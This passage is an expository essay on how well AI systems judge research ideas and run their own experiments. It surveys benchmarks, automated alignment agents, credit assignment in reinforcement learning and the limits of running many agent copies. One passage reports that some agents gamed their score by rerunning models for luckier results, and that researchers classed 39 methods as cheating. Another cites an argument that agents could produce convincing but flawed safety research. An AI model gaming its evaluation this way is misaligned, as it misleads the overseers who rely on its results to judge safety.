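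Experimental results also don't show whether a researcher chose a good problem to work on, which is the first decision a researcher makes. One method can perform far better than another on a task that nobody needs done. A system that always picks the better method could therefore help a researcher carry out a poorly chosen project well.

### How well people judge untested ideas

Wen and colleagues also compared their system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language models. Five people with experience of the topic judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), about what coin-flipping would give, since they judged each pair in only one order. The system was right for 29 pairs (64.4%). With so few pairs, the difference could be luck, and people who had spent months on a topic might do better than people who read two summaries.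 But the experts' low score suggests that mentors may struggle to predict which of two plausible methods will work.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark for judging proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. It measures whether experts agree with one another. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, when a researcher scored one proposal higher than another, the scores of researchers from other pairs favored the same proposal only 53% of the time.

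Discussion alone didn't fix this, as agreement over all the judgements was 49% afterwards. It reached 68% only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Researchers who disagreed often differed in how well they expected a technique to work, or in how much weight they gave to importance, novelty and practicality. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal.

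Baig and colleagues built the final test from 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experts would agree with 77% of these choices. Fable 5, the best of the AI models they tested, agreed with 60%. They averaged the results over both orders of each pair, so chance here is 50%. The other models all scored close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing.

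Models predict citations well and expert preferences badly, probably partly because predicting citations is easier. Two published papers can differ in topic, ambition and results, while the TASTE proposals are all about AI safety and all come from the same model. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models also gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. With the question removed, accuracy on 18 such pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

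Expert preference is the fastest of these labels, but a model that matched it perfectly would repeat the experts' mistakes. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether ratings of research ideas change once the ideas are carried out. Reviewers had already rated 43 written ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 by human experts and 24 by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who had three months to carry it out and spent 103 hours on average. New reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing who or what had proposed them.

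The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the ideas were carried out and lower on every measure afterwards, although with 43 ideas the final differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. Early reviewers had often assumed that the method would work, while later reviewers could see the results and noticed missing comparisons and high running costs. The researchers who carried out the ideas changed only details of the experiments, such as the datasets, so Si and colleagues don't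 think those changes explain much of the fall.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the study doesn't show how good current models' ideas are, but its evidence about reviewers is less likely to be out of date. Reviewers' ratings before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas that seemed most exciting beforehand tended to seem less exciting than the rest afterward. This is a serious problem for Scientific Thinker, because other models judged its ideas from abstracts alone.

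Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 comparisons from the same project, each between a new idea and an existing method. None of the ideas had appeared online, which rules out leakage. The system was right in 21 comparisons, or 63.6%. How much skill this shows is hard to judge without knowing how often the existing method won. If it won 20 of the 33, a system that always chose it would have scored 61%.

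Si and colleagues hope that models trained on past results can eventually replace some of this work by predicting which ideas are worth trying. Published papers provide many such results, but they underrepresent ideas that failed, and testing ideas without that bias takes a lot of skilled work. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours. Producing 6,000 pairs the same way, with two new ideas in each, would take about 1.2 million hours, or more than 600 years of full-time work by one person.

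## AI agents that run their own experiments

Testing research ideas by hand is so slow that collecting enough results to train a judge of such ideas could take one person centuries. An AI agent, a language model that can run programs and act on the results, can test some ideas in under an hour. It gets the results of its own choices, including failures of the kind researchers seldom publish, and can use each result to decide what to try next. So far this works best where experiments finish quickly and a computer can score them.

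### A two-day search for safer models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten common faults of language models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model and had to find a training method that reduced one fault in a small model without making that model less capable.

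For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose an idea and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. Another model checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agent posted the result where the other four could read it, and started again.

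The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 27% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent has to make progress on every benchmark to score above zero.

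Each search produced roughly 150 scored methods, or 30 per agent. If a search ran for the full 48 hours, each agent got a result about every 1.6 hours. A human researcher who runs one four-month test at a time would need ten years to get 30 results.

The top method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

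This comparison is better evidence for the value of feedback than for who has better ideas. The researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals, while the agents could keep the best of 150 attempts. Choosing the best of many attempts also partly selects for luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved their scores by a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Some agents tried to exploit it by rerunning the same model to get a luckier score. The researchers classed 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, including 26 of this kind.

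Opus 4.8 itself didn't change during these searches. The agents stored what they learned in their notes and the shared record of results. When Chen and colleagues stopped the five agents from reading one another's results, the share closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although they ran each version only once. An agent working this way can improve its choices within a project, but the underlying model's research taste doesn't improve.

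### Learning from 25-minute experiments

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tried both ways of learning, first with notes and then by changing the model. They worked on two problems: training a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and improving a method for teaching a model mathematics. A language model proposed ideas, and another program turned them into code, ran them and returned the score. Each training run on the first problem lasted 25 minutes.

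In the version with notes, the model proposed 80 ideas per round for the first problem and 50 for the second, over ten rounds. After the first round, half of its proposals were variations on ideas that had beaten the starting method, and half were new. The share of variations grew in later rounds.

| Problem | Starting method | Best method found by the agents | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
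| Time to train the small model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

The human results come from a public speed contest and from students in a Stanford course. The agents' 0.6-point lead in mathematics is so small that it could come from picking the highest of 500 scores. On the speed problem, the best human method was more than nine times as fast as the agents'.

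The agents did learn from their results, though. Si and colleagues compared three rounds of this search with 240 ideas that the same model proposed without seeing any results. The search was clearly ahead from the second round on, so feedback helped more than extra attempts alone would have. But only one of the three models they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, kept finding better methods as the search went on, while the other two stopped improving early. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

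Changing the model worked less well. Si and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for ideas that scored well. In mathematics, the average score of its ideas rose from 25% to 34%, counting ideas that failed to run as zero, but its best ideas did not improve. On the speed problem, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round were versions of two simple changes, and this number rose to 119 by the last round.

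The model had learned to propose ideas that reliably ran. Complicated ideas crashed more often and received no reward when they did, so training pushed the model away from them before it was clear whether any were excellent. A young physicist who judges her projects by two-year citation counts may learn the same caution. Scientists usually care more about one outstanding result than about a good average, so rewarding each idea for its score can encourage the wrong choices even when the score is accurate and arrives in half an hour.

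### Research without a score

Many research decisions have no benchmark. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic tried to measure how well its models make such decisions. It took records of sessions in which one of its researchers and Claude had investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next.

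A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. It rated the model's step better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. With 129 moments, the margin of error on the 64% figure is about 8 percentage points.

Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it chose moments when the human could have done better. A personal wiki, jc-aiwiki, reports another test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, in which the judge preferred the model's step only about 20% of the time. If that second-hand figure is right and the two kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would prefer the model's step about 42% of the time overall.

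The judge also has the outcome of only the researcher's step. Nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse detour. Similarly, the chemist can't know what the battery electrode would have brought her. And because the judge is another Claude model, its judgments about what makes a sensible next step may resemble those of the models being tested. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of progress, since every model faced the same test, but the test covers choosing the next step in a session, not choosing a problem to spend years on.

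An outside test of whole projects had less favourable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that agents can carry out every experiment in a project and still not produce research that an expert in the subject accepts.

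Those authors knew their questions well enough to reject the work. In other cases, nobody may notice the errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much AI safety research consists of tasks that people find hard to check. Agents could then produce convincing work with serious errors, leading developers to conclude wrongly that their next model was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this danger by choosing faults that already had benchmarks, so their success doesn't show that agents can do research that is hard to check.

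Anthropic's reply to such doubts is that choosing problems may matter less than researchers think. It says most progress in AI comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the field come years apart. That may be true of AI engineering, where engineers often learn within hours whether a fix worked. The argument gives less reason for optimism about fields such as Alzheimer's research, where scientists wait years to find out.

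### Which step earned the reward

An agent that trains on its own results also has to work out which of its actions deserve credit. Many developers use the same group-relative method that Tong and colleagues used for their citation judge, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Credit* that the basic method gives every word the model wrote during an attempt the same credit.

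Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has to heat a mug and put it on a shelf. It makes two attempts of four steps each. The first succeeds and receives a reward of 1, and the second fails and receives 0. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so every step of the first attempt gets a credit of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and every step of the second gets −1.

| Step | Successful attempt | Credit | Failed attempt | Credit |
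|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks up the mug | +1 | Picks up the mug | −1 |
| 2 | Opens an empty drawer | +1 | Heats the mug | −1 |
| 3 | Heats the mug | +1 | Walks to the table | −1 |
| 4 | Puts the mug on the shelf | +1 | Puts the mug on the table | −1 |

Opening the drawer was unnecessary, but it gets as much credit as putting the mug on the shelf. Picking up the mug and heating it were necessary, but the agent did both in each attempt, so their credits roughly cancel. After this round of training, the agent is more likely to open the drawer but only about as likely as before to heat the mug.

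More attempts would correct much of this. If the agent opens the drawer as often when it fails as when it succeeds, the credits for doing so average out to zero. But longer tasks need more attempts. Suppose every step contributes equally and independently to the variation in the final result. Any one step in a 400-step task explains a hundredth as much of that variation as a step in a four-step task, so the agent needs about 100 times as many attempts to detect its effect. Each attempt is also 100 times as long, so the agent needs about 10,000 times as many steps in all.

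In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks. They found that a single success or failure gives developers less information as tasks get longer, so developers look for ways to score the intermediate steps in both training and testing. They also warn that if the step scores used in training and testing rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, the tests won't reveal the mistake.

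### Ways of dividing the credit

Sometimes the environment gives useful feedback at each step. In *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026) used the short messages that a simulated household returns after each action to assign credit. An action gets less credit if the reply is "Nothing happens" and more if the agent has picked something up. A run of unproductive actions lowers the credit further. With a small model, this method succeeded on 95.3% of household tasks, compared with 77.9% for the basic group-relative method and 92.7% for the best competing method. Huo and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper. On a simulated shopping site, their method succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the best competing method.

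An agent can learn from such feedback that an action had an effect, but not that the effect was useful. The rule counts opening things as progress, so in the kitchen example it would give extra credit for opening the empty drawer.

Yin and colleagues instead compare attempts with one another. During a long search for information, their agent writes summaries that cite the earlier steps it considers important. A step gets extra credit if similar steps are cited in several successful attempts and no failed ones, and extra blame if they are cited only in failed attempts. This method beat the strongest existing ones by 8.5 percentage points with a smaller model and 5.6 with a larger one. The test had only 83 questions, so the gains amount to about seven and five more correct answers. The method also assumes that steps contribute independently to the outcome, the condition Minsky identified in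 1961.

An agent can also score its own progress as it works. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model assess its situation before each action. A favourable assessment adds 0.1 to the reward for the attempt and an unfavourable one subtracts 0.1. Success on household tasks rose from 86.7% to 96.9%. All the steps in an attempt still share the same credit, but a failure that nearly worked can earn a higher reward than a hopeless one. Wang and colleagues phase out these scores towards the end of training, because an agent that keeps learning from its own assessments may drift from the real goal.

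The clearest test of delay comes from Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers wood and stone to make tools. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) held back all the rewards for progress until the end of the game. Standard training methods multiply a reward by a fixed factor for every step between it and the action. With a factor of 0.99, an action 150 steps before the reward gets 22% of it, while one 1,000 steps before gets about 0.004%.

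Corcoll and colleagues gave a record of each finished game to a language model, which identified the events that led to the result and estimated how much each contributed. They divided the reward among those events. In one example, a player ends the game with 4 points for wood, a wooden sword and stone. The model first traces the points to those three achievements. When asked what made them possible, it also credits placing a table and making a pickaxe, which earned no points themselves, while keeping the total at 4.

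The test used games limited to 150, 300, 500 and 1,000 steps. A standard method called PPO did little better than random play at every length. With 150 steps, the new method did only slightly better than LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model to divide rewards. With 1,000 steps, it earned about twice as much as LaRe. Longer games also give a player more time to collect things, so the fair comparison is between methods at the same length. In that comparison, the new method's advantage grew with the delay.

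The language model could divide the credit well because it had already learned that a pickaxe needs wood. In a film-recommendation test, the method did worse when Corcoll and colleagues hid the films' names. The method therefore works like the board-game player who rates a new position by its likeness to a familiar one. Prior knowledge can help a researcher in the same way with the parts of a project that follow known chemistry or engineering. But for a question such as whether amyloid causes Alzheimer's disease, the explanation would have to supply knowledge that researchers don't yet have.

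### What a thousand copies can speed up

Developers can run many copies of an agent at once. In another Anthropic study, agents had to find out how well a weaker AI model could train a stronger one. Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours. Nine copies did the work in five days, according to *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026). One copy would have needed 33 days to work the same number of hours.

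Running more copies of an agent produces more results but doesn't make any single experiment finish sooner. The table compares a one-day experiment with a five-year trial, assuming that each copy runs one experiment at a time. The fourth column uses the earlier estimate that a researcher needs 580 results, 290 of each kind, to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30% one. The last column covers a series of ten experiments, each of which depends on the previous result.

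| Experiment | Copies | Results after five years | Time to get 580 results | Time for ten dependent experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 | 1,826 | 580 days | 10 days |
| One day | 1,000 | about 1.8 million | 1 day | 10 days |
| Five years | 1 | 1 | 2,900 years | 50 years |
| Five years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 years | 50 years |

A thousand copies of an agent cut 2,900 years to five. As in a batched bandit problem, they can settle a question in one large round instead of many small ones. But they still make all their choices in the first five years without any results, and a question that depends on ten earlier answers still takes fifty years.

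Many slow experiments also need people or equipment that nobody can copy. A thousand trials the size of TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, which tests donanemab in people without symptoms of Alzheimer's, would need about three million participants. A project like LIGO is the most extreme case, because even a second attempt would cost too much.

With enough copies of an agent, a researcher can reduce confounding by assigning a choice at random, so that half the copies start with one kind of idea and half with another. Skill, equipment and luck should then be about equal in the two groups, so any large difference in results probably comes from the idea. Human scientists can randomize doses or temperatures in their experiments, but not their own career choices.

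Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others. The two sets reached similar scores. With 30 searches in each group, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from human guidance. The agents also read the same human-written literature in all 60 searches, so the result doesn't show that they can do without human ideas. Even with these limits, the comparison provides more evidence about the value of human guidance than a laboratory head could get about her own advice.

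The same study has an example of what goes wrong without such a comparison. More complicated methods tended to score better overall, but among methods from the same stage of a search, the link weakened or reversed. Methods from late in a search were both more complicated and better because the agents had learned more by then, so the overall link doesn't show that agents should aim for complexity.

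Random assignment requires a choice that researchers can repeat under similar conditions. An agent can train the same small model 500 times from the same starting point, but it can make a given discovery only once. Even when the choice can be repeated, the experiment shows only what works under its own conditions. If 1,000 copies of the agent all use the same flawed benchmark, random assignment will reliably favor ideas that exploit the flaw.

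### From short tasks to long ones

Training an agent only on its own long projects could take years. In their reinforcement-learning run on the speed problem, Si and colleagues trained their model for 68 rounds, with 128 ideas per round and eight graphics processors for each idea. If every experiment took its full 25 minutes, the experiments took 28 hours and about 29,000 processor-hours. If each had taken a week, training would have taken 68 weeks and almost 12 million processor-hours. More processors would allow more ideas per round but would not shorten the 68 weeks, because each round uses a model trained on the previous one.

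Chen and colleagues worry that skills with quicker feedback could improve faster than the methods for making models safe. Some faults may appear only when an agent works on its own for days, and researchers would need many such runs to measure them.

The usual reply is that an agent needn't learn everything from long projects. People learn to write clearly, find errors and design fair tests in exercises that take hours, then use these skills in work that takes years. If agents can do the same, developers could train them on millions of short tasks and use them on long ones.

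Some evidence fits the idea that models carry skills over from short tasks to longer ones. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude could complete software tasks that take people four minutes, and that two years later it could complete tasks that take them twelve hours. But those times measure how long a person needs, not how long a model waits for a result. The trend also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from skills learned on short tasks and how much came from larger models or longer training tasks.

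The agents' discoveries are easier to check than their skills. The best methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found in half-hour experiments still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. They brought its safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether such improvements would last through long further training on other tasks.

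Other results carried over less well or remain untested. Anthropic says the agents' 97% result on training a stronger model with a weaker one didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. Si and colleagues didn't test their best methods at a larger scale. All these cases concern whether a method found on a small model works on a larger one. None of the studies tested whether an agent that gets better at choosing half-hour experiments also gets better at choosing five-year projects.

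Short experiments could be valuable even if they only weakly predict long-run results. Suppose an agent tests 150 ideas in short experiments, and their scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the ideas' long-run results. If both follow bell curves, the idea with the best short score will on average do about 0.8 standard deviations better in the long run than a typical idea. That is about as good as running three ideas to the end and keeping the best. With a correlation of 0.1, the gain falls to about 0.26 standard deviations, which is less than the gain from running two ideas to the end and keeping the better one.

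Developers therefore need to know how strong the link is. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast the results of experiments and looking for quick measurements that predict slow outcomes. To check such a measurement, developers have to compare it with the slow outcomes. If the true correlation is 0.3, they need about 85 completed long projects for an 80% chance of detecting any link. An AI developer could use 85 copies of an agent to run those projects at the same time, but the check would still take five years if each project takes that long.
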